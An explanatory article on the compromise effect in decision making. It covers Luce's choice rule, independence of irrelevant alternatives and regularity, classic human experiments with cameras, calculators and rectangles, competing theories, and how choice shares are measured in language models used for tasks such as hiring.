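# The compromise effect in language model decisions

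## Choice sets, choice shares and what consistency requires

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when a more extreme option is added, which puts the original option in the middle of the range. Marketing researchers first measured the effect in shoppers. Since 2024, researchers have also looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now use these models to help with decisions such as whom to hire.

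Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and gives equal weight to two skills, clinical decision-making and patient care. One candidate has 3 years of experience in the first and 6 in the second, written (3, 6). Another has (6, 3). The two are about equally good, so over many such decisions a recruiter might pick each about half the time. Then a third candidate applies, with (1, 8). How often should the recruiter now pick each of the first two?

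The newcomer also has nine years in total, so the recruiter may sometimes choose them. But the first two candidates have not changed, and it is hard to see why (3, 6) should now be a better hire than (6, 3). The compromise effect occurs if the recruiter nonetheless picks (3, 6) more often than before. The numbers come from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), which presented such candidates to two OpenAI models.

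The candidates on offer form a *choice set*. The qualities on which options differ, here the two skills, are *attributes*. An option's *choice share* is the proportion of choices it receives or, for a language model, the probability that the model picks it.

### The two-attribute space

Each candidate can be plotted as a point, with years of clinical decision-making on the horizontal axis and years of patient care on the vertical axis. Moving right or up is always an improvement. The candidates (3, 6) and (6, 3) are mirror images, the first towards the upper left and the second towards the lower right. The straight line through them slopes downwards, and each step along it trades one year of one skill for one year of the other.

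The *target* is the option the experimenter expects to gain, here (3, 6). Its rival, (6, 3), is the *competitor*. The third option, (1, 8), is the *decoy*, which the experimenter adds to test whether it shifts choices between the other two. These names describe the options' roles in the experiment, not their merit. If the experimenter adds (8, 1) instead of (1, 8), (6, 3) becomes the target.

The decoy (1, 8) lies on the same line as the other two candidates, beyond the target, which makes it an extreme decoy. No candidate in this set beats another on both skills, so the set is a *trade-off set*. The target is now the *middle option* because its value on each skill lies between those of the other two.

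A different decoy, (2, 5), has one year less than the target on both skills. The target therefore *dominates* it, and there is no reason to hire the decoy over the target. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because the decoy has 5 years of patient care and the competitor has only 3. If adding this decoy raises the target's share, the result is the *attraction effect*. A candidate at (2, 2) would be worse than both the target and the competitor on both skills, so it would favour neither.

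The attraction and compromise effects both help the target, but they use different kinds of decoy. A sensible recruiter would never pick the attraction decoy, (2, 5), but could reasonably pick the compromise decoy, (1, 8).

Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, draw the same map with road bikes that differ in weight and price. They add a decoy that closely resembles one bike without being clearly better or worse. Such a decoy tends to take choices from the bike it resembles, which improves the dissimilar bike's relative position. This is the *similarity effect*, and it can work against the compromise effect. A candidate at (2, 7) would make the target the middle option, which should help the target, but it would also closely resemble the target, which should hurt it. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how far out the experimenter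 places the extreme decoy.

### Luce's rule and independence of irrelevant alternatives

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for choices that involve chance. Give each option i a positive number v_i, its strength. The probability of choosing i from a set S is then its portion of the total strength in the set:

P(i | S) = v_i / (sum of v_j over every option j in S)

If a recruiter counts only total years, all three candidates are equally strong, so each candidate in the pair gets half of the choices and each in the trio gets a third.

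Now take any two options a and b in the same set and divide one probability by the other. The sum appears in both denominators and cancels:

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = v_a / v_b

The right-hand side does not include any other option in the set, so the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Under IIA, a new option takes share from the existing options in proportion to the shares they already had. If (1, 8) is added and gets 20% of the choices, each earlier candidate keeps 80% of its old share, so two candidates with 50% each fall to 40% each.

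Fixed odds are equivalent to Luce's original axiom, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out. If every option has some chance against every other, the axiom also implies that choice probabilities take the form above. Luce valued the axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and the paper makes this precise by proving that a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when it picks only among the options that are best by some stable preference and breaks ties among them consistently. The paper's version also lets a hopeless option such as (2, 5) have zero probability, which is impossible when all strengths are strictly positive.

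### Regularity, and three sets of shares

A weaker requirement is *regularity*: adding an option never raises the choice probability of an option already there. In symbols, for any new option k,

P(i | S with k added) ≤ P(i | S)

Under Luce's rule, adding an option never raises an existing option's share, because the new option's strength is added to the denominator but not the numerator. Many choosers who break Luce's rule still satisfy this condition, which is called regularity. The shares below are invented, and each set starts from an even split between target and competitor.

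| | Target (3, 6) | Competitor (6, 3) | Extreme decoy (1, 8) | Target-to-competitor ratio | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 | – |
| Set A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.0 | none |
| Set B | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 | IIA |
| Set C | 60% | 25% | 15% | 2.4 | IIA and regularity |

In set B the decoy takes 18 of its 20 points from the competitor. This changes the ratio of the target's share to the competitor's, so IIA fails, but regularity holds because neither share has risen. In set C the target's share rises by ten points, which violates regularity. Any set that violates regularity also violates IIA, because if the target's share rose and the ratio stayed the same, the competitor's share would also rise and the total would exceed 100%.

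Only set C shows the compromise effect in the strict sense, a rise in the target's own share. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more loosely, applying it to a camera experiment in which the middle camera kept its half of the choices while the cheaper camera's share fell. Valkanova and Yordanov use the strict measure, the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it, and note that it should detect fewer cases than other definitions.

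Breaking IIA is often not a problem. Kruis and colleagues retell an old objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a listener picks a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5. The listener is then offered a second recording of the same symphony and likes it exactly as much as the first. Luce's rule gives the three recordings strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so the probability of choosing Debussy should fall to 3/7, and a person who preferred Debussy now mostly ends up with Beethoven. The sensible answer is that Debussy stays at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest equally. This changes the odds of Debussy against the first Beethoven recording from 3:2 to 3:1, which breaks IIA but not regularity.

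A mixed group of choosers can also change the odds between two options, even if each member follows a fixed ranking. For example, half of a hiring panel might look only at clinical decision-making and half only at patient care, so that they split evenly between two candidates. When (1, 8) applies, the patient-care half switches to the newcomer. Their previous choice falls from 50% to 0, while the other original candidate stays at 50%. Such a panel can never raise the target's share when an option is added, because no member becomes more likely to pick the target and so the average over members cannot rise.

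A breach of regularity is stronger evidence because it rules out the explanation that the result came from a mix of consistent choosers with different tastes. People do breach regularity. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment on the attraction effect by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, in which 36% of one group chose a nice pen over six dollars. A second group was also offered a less attractive pen as a decoy. Only 2% chose the decoy, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%.

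### How a language model comes to have a choice share

One person making one decision yields a name and no share. A language model can yield a share from a single question, because of the way it produces text. It writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it as

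P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x) / τ) / (sum of exp(u_j(x) / τ) over every token j)

Here x is the prompt, u_i(x) is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature. If the prompt lists the candidates as A, B and C and asks for one letter, the probabilities of those letters are the candidates' choice shares.

*Temperature* is the number that divides every logit before the softmax. If one of two options has a logit 0.4 higher than the other, its share is about 60% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.1. A very high temperature brings both shares close to 50%.

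The formula is Luce's rule, with exp(u_i(x) / τ) as the strength, so a language model satisfies IIA within a single prompt, as Buchanan and Foster point out. But adding a candidate changes the prompt, and every logit depends on the whole prompt, so the strengths of A and B can change when C joins the list. IIA for a language model is therefore a claim about two prompts, and it has to be tested.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how adding a category changes the odds between the right answer and its closest rival. The models sorted messages and news items into categories, so the study does not test compromise directly. One small model scored each category separately, and adding a category barely changed those odds. Another model had all the categories listed in its prompt, and adding one typically changed the log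 odds by about 1, roughly the difference between a 50–50 split and a 73–27 split.

Adding an option can also violate regularity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question on how important family is. When "not at all important" is added to the answers, a model's share for "very important" might rise from 75% to 84% and its share for "not very important" fall from 15% to 7%, even though the added answer gets hardly any support.

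### Reading a share and sampling one

If a company has published a model's weights, researchers can read the logits directly and calculate the exact share from one run of the model. But several tokens can stand for the same answer ("A" and "a", with or without a space), and a model may put some probability on tokens that aren't answers. Buchanan and Foster found that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability outside the listed options. Researchers therefore add up the probabilities for the variants of each letter and rescale the totals to sum to 100%.

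Some closed models also report token probabilities. For one version of GPT-3.5, Valkanova and Yordanov could use the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. These were not available for GPT-4, so they asked it the same question repeatedly at temperature 1 and counted the answers, 600 for each choice set. With 600 answers and a true share near 50%, the standard error is about two percentage points for one share and nearly three for the difference between two such shares. The target's two-point loss in set B would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

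The 600 answers came from six orderings of the candidates, a hundred from each, to account for *order effects*, which are changes in choice caused by an option's position in the list or the letter it carries. These effects can be very large. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o two identical investment portfolios, it put almost all its probability on one of the two labels. Averaging over orderings cancels this kind of bias, but the average, like the hiring panel, can break IIA even if the model obeys IIA in each ordering. If the model obeys regularity in each ordering, the average does too, provided the orderings with and without the decoy match. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Do large language models rank moral values?* When they averaged each model's answers over different scenarios and orderings, four of five models appeared to rank moral values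 consistently, but the averaged rankings did not match those in the individual sets.

Choice shares are harder to read directly from models that reason before they answer. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting and reports token probabilities only with its reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. For such a model, researchers have to estimate the share by sampling at whatever temperature the company has chosen.

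Wasson and colleagues turn reasoning off and measure the probability of the first token of the answer. They call treating this probability as a preference an assumption, since models that elaborate first can reach different conclusions. The same model may therefore have different choice shares depending on whether they are measured from first-token probabilities or counted from reasoned answers. If an older model is measured at its first token and a newer one after reasoning, a difference between them could come from the model or the method.

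## The compromise effect in human choice

Researchers who study people measure the compromise effect in two ways, and the same data can show the effect on one measure and not on the other. Write t for the target, c for the competitor and d for an extreme decoy that makes t the middle option. The *absolute measure* is the strict one introduced earlier, a rise in the target's own share:

P(t | {t, c, d}) > P(t | {t, c})

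This is a breach of regularity. The *relative measure* leaves out the choices that went to the decoy and looks at how the rest divide between target and competitor. The effect occurs if

P(t | {t, c, d}) / [P(t | {t, c, d}) + P(c | {t, c, d})] > P(t | {t, c})

Under IIA the two sides are equal, so a gain on this measure violates IIA, but not necessarily regularity. In set B of the invented shares above, the target has 60% of the choices that did not go to the decoy, although its own share has fallen. To gain on the absolute measure, the target has to take more choices from the competitor than it loses to the decoy. Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, also distinguish the two, noting that a third option can change how attractive one option is compared with another and can even raise an option's market share.

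### Two cameras and three

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) showed students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a store catalogue. One group of 106 chose between two models, and another group of 115 chose among the same two and a much more expensive third.

| | $169.99 model | $239.99 model | $469.99 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 50% | 50% | – |
| Three cameras | 22% | 57% | 21% |

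Of the people who did not choose the most expensive camera, 72% took the middle one, a gain of 22 points on the relative measure and more than three standard errors. The gain on the absolute measure is only 7 points, about one standard error with groups of this size. The experiment therefore shows a clear relative gain but cannot establish a violation of regularity. Simonson and Tversky tested only the relative gain, and they note that such effects "need not violate regularity". Kruis and colleagues describe the same experiment with rounded numbers.

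Simonson and Tversky also tested whether the second group had learned something from the expensive camera, such as that $239.99 is a modest price. They repeated the experiment with people who had all looked through the same five cameras beforehand, including these three, and got the same result.

The middle camera's relative gain is stronger evidence against fixed tastes than a violation of IIA alone, which a mixed group of consistent choosers can also produce, as the hiring panel did. Someone who would pick the $469.99 camera out of three would probably pick the $239.99 camera over the $169.99 one. If everyone had fixed tastes like this, the new camera would take its 21% from the middle camera, leaving shares of 50%, 29% and 21%. The middle camera's relative share would fall to 37%, but in the experiment it rose to 72%. Fixed tastes predict that an added extreme option should reduce the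 middle option's share proportionally more than the opposite extreme's, which Simonson and Tversky call the *betweenness inequality*. It follows from consistent preferences only under some further conditions, which they consider very plausible.

For a full compromise effect, Simonson and Tversky also require the middle option to gain against both of its neighbours. No group in the camera experiment chose between the $239.99 and $469.99 models, so it tests only one of these gains. They tested both with cassette players at about $40, $65 and $150. The $65 player got 55% of the choices when paired with the cheap one and 40% when paired with the expensive one. When all three were offered, it got 48%, the expensive player 43% and the cheap one 9%. Among people who chose either it or the cheap one, its share therefore rose from 55% to 84%. Against the expensive one, the same measure rose from 40%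 to 53%, which was not significant.

They call this one-sided pattern *polarization*, and they found it again with dental insurance, binoculars and personal computers, where the low-quality, low-price option always lost the most share. The cassette player results also show how much the absolute measure depends on the starting pair. Adding the expensive player lowered the $65 model's share by 7 points, while adding the cheap one raised it by 8.

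### Simonson's experiments

Simonson (1989) predicted the effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* before anyone had measured it. In his main experiment, 372 marketing students at three American universities imagined shopping for themselves. Each product had two attributes, and each student saw one of several versions of the choice set. The table gives each option's share when it was in the middle and when it was not. It lists both shares for an option that appeared outside the middle in two sets.

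| Product | Option | Share when not in the middle | Share in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | $299, picture quality 80 | 23% | 48% |
| Television | $350, picture quality 85 | 43% | 51% |
| Apartment | 6 miles away, condition 75 | 50% | 66% |
| Calculator battery | 12 hours, 2% risk of corrosion | 40% | 66% |
| Calculator battery | 14 hours, 4% risk of corrosion | 34% | 60% |
| Calculator | 16 functions, 3% risk of repair | 26% | 48% |
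| Calculator | 24 functions, 5% risk of repair | 36%, 47% | 45% |
| Calculator | 32 functions, 7% risk of repair | 29% | 40% |
| Mouthwash | fresh breath 70, germ killing 70 | 17% | 42% |
| Mouthwash | fresh breath 80, germ killing 60 | 11%, 52% | 47% |
| Mouthwash | fresh breath 90, germ killing 50 | 36% | 38% |

Simonson reports an average gain of 17.5 points. He counts nine of the 11 differences as significant, one of them only at the 10% level.

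These gains are large, but most of them are not gains over a pair. The two televisions had shares of 23% and 43% when they were not in the middle. Those shares add up to only 66%, so they must come from sets of three in which the other television was in the middle. When each television was in the middle, the shares were 48% and 51%, which add up to 99%. The two shares in the original pair must add up to 100%, so the televisions cannot both have gained on the absolute measure.

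For calculators and mouthwashes, Simonson ordered five versions of each product and showed students three neighbouring ones, never a pair, so an option could be at the end of one set and in the middle of another. With this design, an option's share can change just because its rivals are weaker. The calculator with 24 functions got a 47% share at the end of a set in which the calculator at the other end, with 8 functions, got only 5%. It got 45% in the middle of a set with stronger rivals.

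Comparing two options that appear together in both sets avoids this problem. Simonson and Tversky did so with the same data and found a relative gain for the middle option. Among students who chose either the 16-function or the 24-function calculator, 51% took the 16-function one when it was in the middle, compared with 37% when the 24-function one was in the middle. Their own experiment with portable grills, which varied in cooking area and weight, gave the same pattern. The middle grill got 40%, 44% and 47% of the choices in three overlapping sets, although it was a different grill each time.

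The apartments and batteries come closest to an absolute test. Students read about an extreme option but learned that it was unavailable, so it could not take choices from the others, and the absolute and relative measures coincide. When only two apartments were described, 50% of students chose the one 6 miles away. This rose to 66% when they also read about an unavailable apartment one mile away, making the 6-mile apartment the middle option. For the batteries, Simonson and Tversky supply the missing shares in the pair, which were 57% for the 12-hour battery and 43% for the 14-hour one. Being in the middle raised these shares by 9 and 17 points respectively. The 9-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors, but the 17-point gain is more than two and a half. These results do not strictly violate regularity, because students could choose only the same two options throughout.

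Simonson also fitted a version of Luce's rule in which an option's strength depended on its attributes, how important each student said those attributes were, and whether the option was in the middle. Being in the middle multiplied an option's strength by about 1.9. Among three otherwise equal options, the middle one would be chosen 48% of the time and the others 26% each.

He expected the effect to be stronger among people who might have to defend their choices, because the middle option is a safe pick when the judges' tastes are unknown. In a pilot study with 147 students, he promised some confidentiality and told the others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. Both groups showed the compromise effect, but it was significantly stronger in the group that expected an evaluation.

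The main experiment did not confirm this. The average gain was only 2.6 points larger among students who expected an evaluation, and the difference was not significant. The warning may have been too weak, since the students who received it rated their chance of having to justify their choices at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.2 for the others. The warning made more of an impression at Simonson's own university, and there it did strengthen the effect significantly. But that result comes from only part of the sample, so it carries less weight than the full-sample test.

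Simonson then asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but no easier to justify. When he asked whom they would rather criticise, 65 picked a person who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked a person who tends to choose them. Some called the person who chooses middle options "wishy washy". In a last study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. They talked longer before picking a middle option than before picking an extreme one, and most of those who picked a middle option gave its position as their reason.

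### Moving one decoy around

The compromise effect is easy to confuse with the attraction and similarity effects, because moving the decoy slightly can turn one into another. In the earlier example of the nurses, the target is at (3, 6) and the competitor is at (6, 3). An attraction decoy at (2, 6) is worse than the target only on clinical decision-making, the target's weaker skill. A decoy at (3, 5) is also an attraction decoy, but it is worse on patient care, the target's stronger skill.

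Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, asked people to pick the largest of three rectangles, with height and width as the attributes. A decoy that was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute produced a clear attraction effect, but one that was worse on the target's stronger attribute had little effect.

If the decoy at (2, 6) gets one more year of patient care, it moves to (2, 7), and the target no longer dominates it. As mentioned earlier, the compromise effect should help the target in this case, and the similarity effect should hurt it.

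Suppose the target and competitor start at 50% each and the decoy then gets 20% of the choices. If 15 of those 20 points come from the target, the target drops to 35% and the competitor to 45%, so the target's relative share falls to 44%. If most of the points come from the competitor instead, as in set B, the target's relative share rises. An experiment measures only the net change, so a result of zero could mean that neither effect occurred or that the two cancelled out.

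Simonson saw this problem and predicted only a relative gain for the middle option, because its own share could rise or fall. He also tried to weaken the similarity effect. The two televisions in the original pair were $51 and 5 quality points apart, and he placed each extreme decoy three times as far from its neighbour, $153 and 15 points away. In the nurse example, this would mean moving the decoy along the line to (1, 8) or beyond. The unavailable apartments and batteries dealt with the problem more completely, because nobody could switch to them. In *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, Dumbalska and colleagues moved the decoy across the whole attribute space.

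An attraction decoy does not have this disadvantage, because hardly anyone wants it. Simonson also tested attraction on the same students, using beers and cars, and for these tests the shares in the original pair are known. A car with a smooth ride but poor fuel economy rose from 39% in the pair to 62% when he added a car that it dominated. All four options he tested this way gained share, by 8 to 23 points. The dominated options got no more than about 5%, so the targets lost very little to them. An absolute gain is much harder when the added option is an extreme camera that attracts 21% of buyers.

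### How well the effect holds up

Cai and Pleskac later found a similar pattern on the two measures when they pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations in *Where are the context effects?* The attraction, similarity and compromise effects all had a robust influence on relative share, but the attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute share. They add that nearly all of the studies arranged the options' attributes in one very specific way, so the results may not carry over to other arrangements.

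The effect also seems to extend beyond shopping, though the evidence is weaker. Trueblood and colleagues tested compromise with rectangles of equal area, where the middle one was intermediate in both height and width. Each of 59 students made 360 such choices. They chose the middle rectangle 42% of the time and its competitor 40%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The researchers argue that a one-tailed test, which would make the result significant, is justified because they had predicted the direction of the difference. Even so, the two-point gap is small compared with the gaps they list for Simonson's products (16 points) and for an earlier experiment in which people drew inferences from evidence (10 points). They suggest that effects may shrink when people choose quickly, and cite experiments by Jonathan Pettibone in which the attraction and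 compromise effects grew when people had more time.

The layout of the options can even reverse the effect. A shop can list three cameras in a table, with prices in one row and quality ratings in another, or describe each camera in its own box. The table makes it easy to compare the cameras one attribute at a time, while the boxes encourage people to consider each camera as a whole. Cataldo and Cohen (2018) tested both layouts for all three effects. When they presented the options attribute by attribute, they found the usual compromise effect. When they presented them one by one, the effect reversed, and people chose the target less often with the decoy that put it in the middle.

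But layout cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood paid online workers to choose among small counting jobs and then do some of those they picked. For example, the middle job might have three screens of 16 shapes, while the others had four screens of 12 and two screens of 24, so each job had 48 shapes. The first experiment showed each job in its own box, and the second used a table that lined up the attributes. The attraction and compromise effects reversed in both.

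The workers' experience of the jobs did not remove these context effects either, contrary to Simonson and Tversky's expectation that context would matter less to people with well-established preferences.

Most of the evidence comes from choices that cost the participants nothing. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects on product choice, from 129 articles in leading marketing journals. Of these tests, 134 examined the compromise effect. Only 17 of the 134 required at least some participants to pay for the product they chose, and only 22 let people decline to buy anything. Just two took place in a real consumer setting, such as a restaurant or a retailer's website. The effect was significant at least once under each of these conditions, but that is weak evidence, and the review does not estimate the effect's average size.

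Lang also collects studies that varied such conditions directly, and several suggest that hypothetical choices exaggerate the effect. Two studies by Müller and colleagues found a weaker compromise effect when people had to pay, although a later study by Guo found no clear difference. Dhar and Simonson found that letting people buy nothing weakened the compromise effect and strengthened the attraction effect. Other studies found a weaker compromise effect among people who knew the product well and among those who cared more about price than quality.

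Kim and colleagues found a stronger compromise effect when the target also appeared in the middle of the display. Shops and experimenters often list products from cheapest to most expensive, which puts the mid-priced option in the middle of the list. Unless an experiment varies the order, some of what looks like a compromise effect may be due to the option's position.

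## Why a middle option gains share in people

When candidate (1, 8) applies for the nursing job, candidate (3, 6) gains share relative to candidate (6, 3), although neither has changed. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, which are compatible with one another. Most make the same prediction for a standard experiment, so the evidence that distinguishes them comes mainly from unusual experiments.

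### A choice that is easy to defend

Simonson assumes that people are often unsure how much each attribute matters to them, and that they look for reasons when their preferences leave them undecided. With two candidates, a recruiter can only argue that one skill is more important. Once (1, 8) is on the list, the recruiter can also argue that (3, 6) combines both skills. Simonson cites an earlier experiment by Joel Huber and Christopher Puto, who added slightly inferior decoys and heard participants describe the favoured option as the "safe" or "compromise" one.

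The middle option is also the safest pick when the chooser doesn't know the judge's tastes. Suppose the recruiter's manager turns out to care about only one of the two skills. The table shows how many years each candidate would then fall short of the best candidate on that skill.

| Candidate | Only clinical decision-making matters | Only patient care matters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
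| (3, 6) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 8) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without (1, 8), the worst case is 3 for both original options. Adding (1, 8) raises it to 5 for (6, 3) but leaves it at 3 for (3, 6), which is now the middle option. Simonson describes the middle option as the choice with the smallest maximum error.

If this explanation is right, people should favour the middle option more when they expect others to judge them, and should find that option easier to justify. Simonson's own tests gave mixed support for the first prediction and none for the second, although people expected less criticism for choosing the middle option.

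Simonson concludes that people use the middle position to break a tie after they have weighed the attributes and still have no clear favourite. Of his think-aloud recordings that ended in a middle choice, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of the others, which suggests that people don't pick the middle to save effort.

The weakness of Simonson's account is that reasons are easy to find after a choice. He gives the example of someone who buys bread because it tastes good, where calling the taste a reason adds nothing to the fact that the person likes it. The account is more informative when the reason comes from how the options relate to each other, as it does for a middle option. But the compromise effect also appears when choices are confidential. Simonson answers that people justify their choices to themselves too, which is plausible but makes the account harder to refute.

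### Disadvantages that count for more

Simonson and Tversky start from *loss aversion*, the finding that people give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They extend this to comparisons between options, where an option's disadvantages relative to the others count for more than its advantages. A middle option has only small disadvantages, while each extreme has a large one. They call the result *extremeness aversion*.

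Candidates (6, 3) and (3, 6) are each three years ahead on one skill and three years behind on the other. If every year behind counts double, each scores 3 − 6 = −3 in the comparison, so they are tied. More generally, when any two candidates on the line are compared, each loses as many points as the number of years between them on either skill.

| Candidate | Against (6, 3) | Against (3, 6) | Against (1, 8) | Total |
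|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | – | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| (3, 6) | −3 | – | −2 | −5 |
| (1, 8) | −5 | −2 | – | −7 |

The tie has become a three-point lead for (3, 6). If losses and gains counted equally, the comparisons would be worth 3 − 3, 5 − 5 and 2 − 2, so every total would be zero and there would be no compromise effect.

How much the shares move depends on how closely choices follow the scores. If the totals go into the softmax formula, the target's share rises from 50% to 84% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5, it falls from 50% to 45%, although the target gets 65% of the choices that do not go to the decoy. The same rule can therefore produce the effect on both measures or only on the relative one.

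The rule also produces polarization, the one-sided pattern that Simonson and Tversky found with cassette players, if it is changed so that only shortfalls in quality count double. Here the first number in each pair is affordability and the second is quality. Adding the expensive option (1, 8) then increases the middle option's lead over the cheap one from 3 points to 6, but the middle option trails the expensive one by 2 points whether or not the cheap one is available.

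The rule explains the similarity effect less well. The target leads the competitor by 3 points wherever the decoy lies on the line beyond the target, because moving the decoy further out lowers both options' scores by the same amount. The lead is still 3 points when the decoy is at (2, 7), where it closely resembles the target.

Reversals are a bigger problem for the rule. Spektor and colleagues report that the compromise effect reverses when people learn about lotteries by observing their outcomes instead of reading a description. The rule can produce a reversal only if gains count for more than losses, and it doesn't explain why their relative weight should depend on how people learned about the options.

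### Comparing two options at a time

In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues explain both the compromise effect and its reversals by what people attend to. In their model, a person compares two options on one attribute at a time. Preference for the better option grows at a rate equal to the gap between them, and preference for the other falls at the same rate. Attention then moves to another comparison, and this continues until preference for one option reaches a threshold.

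The model produces the compromise effect if people spend longer comparing similar values. The extra time makes preference for the target more variable, but it gives no option on the line an average advantage, because every favourable comparison has an equally unfavourable one on the other attribute.

In one simulation, the target is at (0.4, 0.6), the competitor at (0.6, 0.4) and the decoy at (0.05, 0.95). The average length of a comparison is exp(−5 × gap). Multiplying this by the gap gives the typical change in preference, which is 0.074 for the target and competitor, 0.061 for the target and decoy, and 0.035 for the competitor and decoy. The two larger changes both involve the target, so preference for it varies the most. It falls as often as it rises, but only a rise can end the decision, so the target tends to reach the threshold first.

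If people instead spend longer on dissimilar values, the comparison between the two extremes produces the largest swings, and the effect reverses. Trueblood and colleagues tested this with 99 online participants, who chose among businesses that two financial advisers had rated. Before each choice, one group had to find the two businesses that each adviser had rated most similarly, and the other group had to find the two rated least similarly.

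The model's prediction failed for the compromise effect. The target's relative share was 62% in the group that looked for similar ratings and 56% in the other group, where the model predicted less than half. A separate experiment on the attraction effect fit the model better, with relative shares of 55% and 47%, though the evidence for a reversal was weak.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then looked at where the options appeared on the screen. In the group that looked for dissimilar ratings, the target's relative share was 65% when it was in the middle row and 51% or 53% in the other rows. They suggest that people find it easier to compare neighbouring options, so the one in the middle row gets more attention. They also had to make comparison times more sensitive to similarity before their simulations produced a compromise effect.

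Older data support a role for screen position. Trueblood and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 75 students picked the largest of three rectangles arranged in a row. The table gives the target's relative share in the compromise trials.

| Rectangle in the middle of the row | Target's relative share in the two possible orders |
|---|---|
| Target | 57%, 59% |
| Decoy | 56%, 48% |
| Competitor | 47%, 41% |

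The six orders average about 51%, so pooling them hides a difference of 17 points between the most and least favourable.

Timing also gives the account some support. Spektor and colleagues describe an analysis of eight experiments in which the attraction effect was reversed in very fast decisions and normal in slower ones. The compromise effect followed a similar course but emerged later. We would expect this pattern if preferences build up through a series of comparisons.

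### Values scaled to the set

Another family of models assumes that people judge each value relative to the others on offer. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice* by placing decoys throughout the attribute space.

Their online participants first guessed the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each house twice. The researchers used these guesses to measure how each person judged the houses' quality. They then gave the houses new rents and asked participants to pick the best deal out of three, then the second best. Two of the three houses had fixed levels of quality and price, one cheap and modest and the other expensive and attractive. The third could come from any cell of a ten-by-ten grid of quality and price, including cells that made it better than both of the others. Participants earned bonuses for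 choices that agreed with their earlier guesses. The analysis covered 189 people.

Participants favoured the expensive house throughout, giving it a relative share of about 70%. Attraction and compromise decoys each shifted relative shares by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the expected direction. A decoy that was better than one of the two houses pushed choices towards the other, an effect the researchers call *repulsion*. They found no significant similarity effect.

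People with a strong attraction effect also tended to have a strong compromise effect (r = 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (r = −0.46). A single pattern explained about 95% of the variation in the map. The researchers take this as a sign that all three effects have one cause, which they describe with an S-shaped curve:

u(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m − c) / s))

Here x is an option's value on one attribute, and m is the average of that value across all the options. s sets how gradual the curve is, and c moves its steepest point above or below the average. An option's total value is the weighted sum of the results for its attributes. The next table applies the formula to the nurses, with s = 1 and equal weights.

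| Candidate | c = 0 | c = −1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| (1, 8) | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.83 |

When c is zero, the candidates tie because each is as far above the average on one skill as below it on the other, and the curve weights the two distances equally. When c is negative, the curve is steepest below the average, so being far behind on one skill hurts a candidate more than being far ahead on the other helps. This favours the middle candidate. A positive c does the opposite and reverses the compromise effect. In the original pair, (6, 3) and (3, 6) tie for any c.

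This could explain why some experiments find a compromise effect and others find the reverse, but a model that can fit either result needs further evidence. Dumbalska and colleagues derived the testable prediction that people with a stronger compromise effect should also show more attraction relative to repulsion, and the data confirmed it (r = 0.57). However, decoy effects followed much the same pattern in fast and slow decisions, which does not fit well with the idea that they build up over time.

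The S-shaped curve also has rivals that fit the same data equally well. One of them comes from *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), which compares an option x with every other option y on each attribute n and adds up the results:

V(x) = sum of x_n / (x_n + y_n) over every attribute n and every other option y

When the choice is between (6, 3) and (3, 6), both nurses score 1. With (1, 8) added, (6, 3) scores 2.13, (3, 6) scores 2.18 and (1, 8) scores 1.69. The rule gives losses no extra weight, because whatever one option gains in a comparison, the other loses. The middle candidate scores highest because each further year of an advantage adds less. Against (1, 8), having 6 years of experience instead of 3 raises a candidate's score by 0.11 for clinical decision-making and by 0.16 for patient care.

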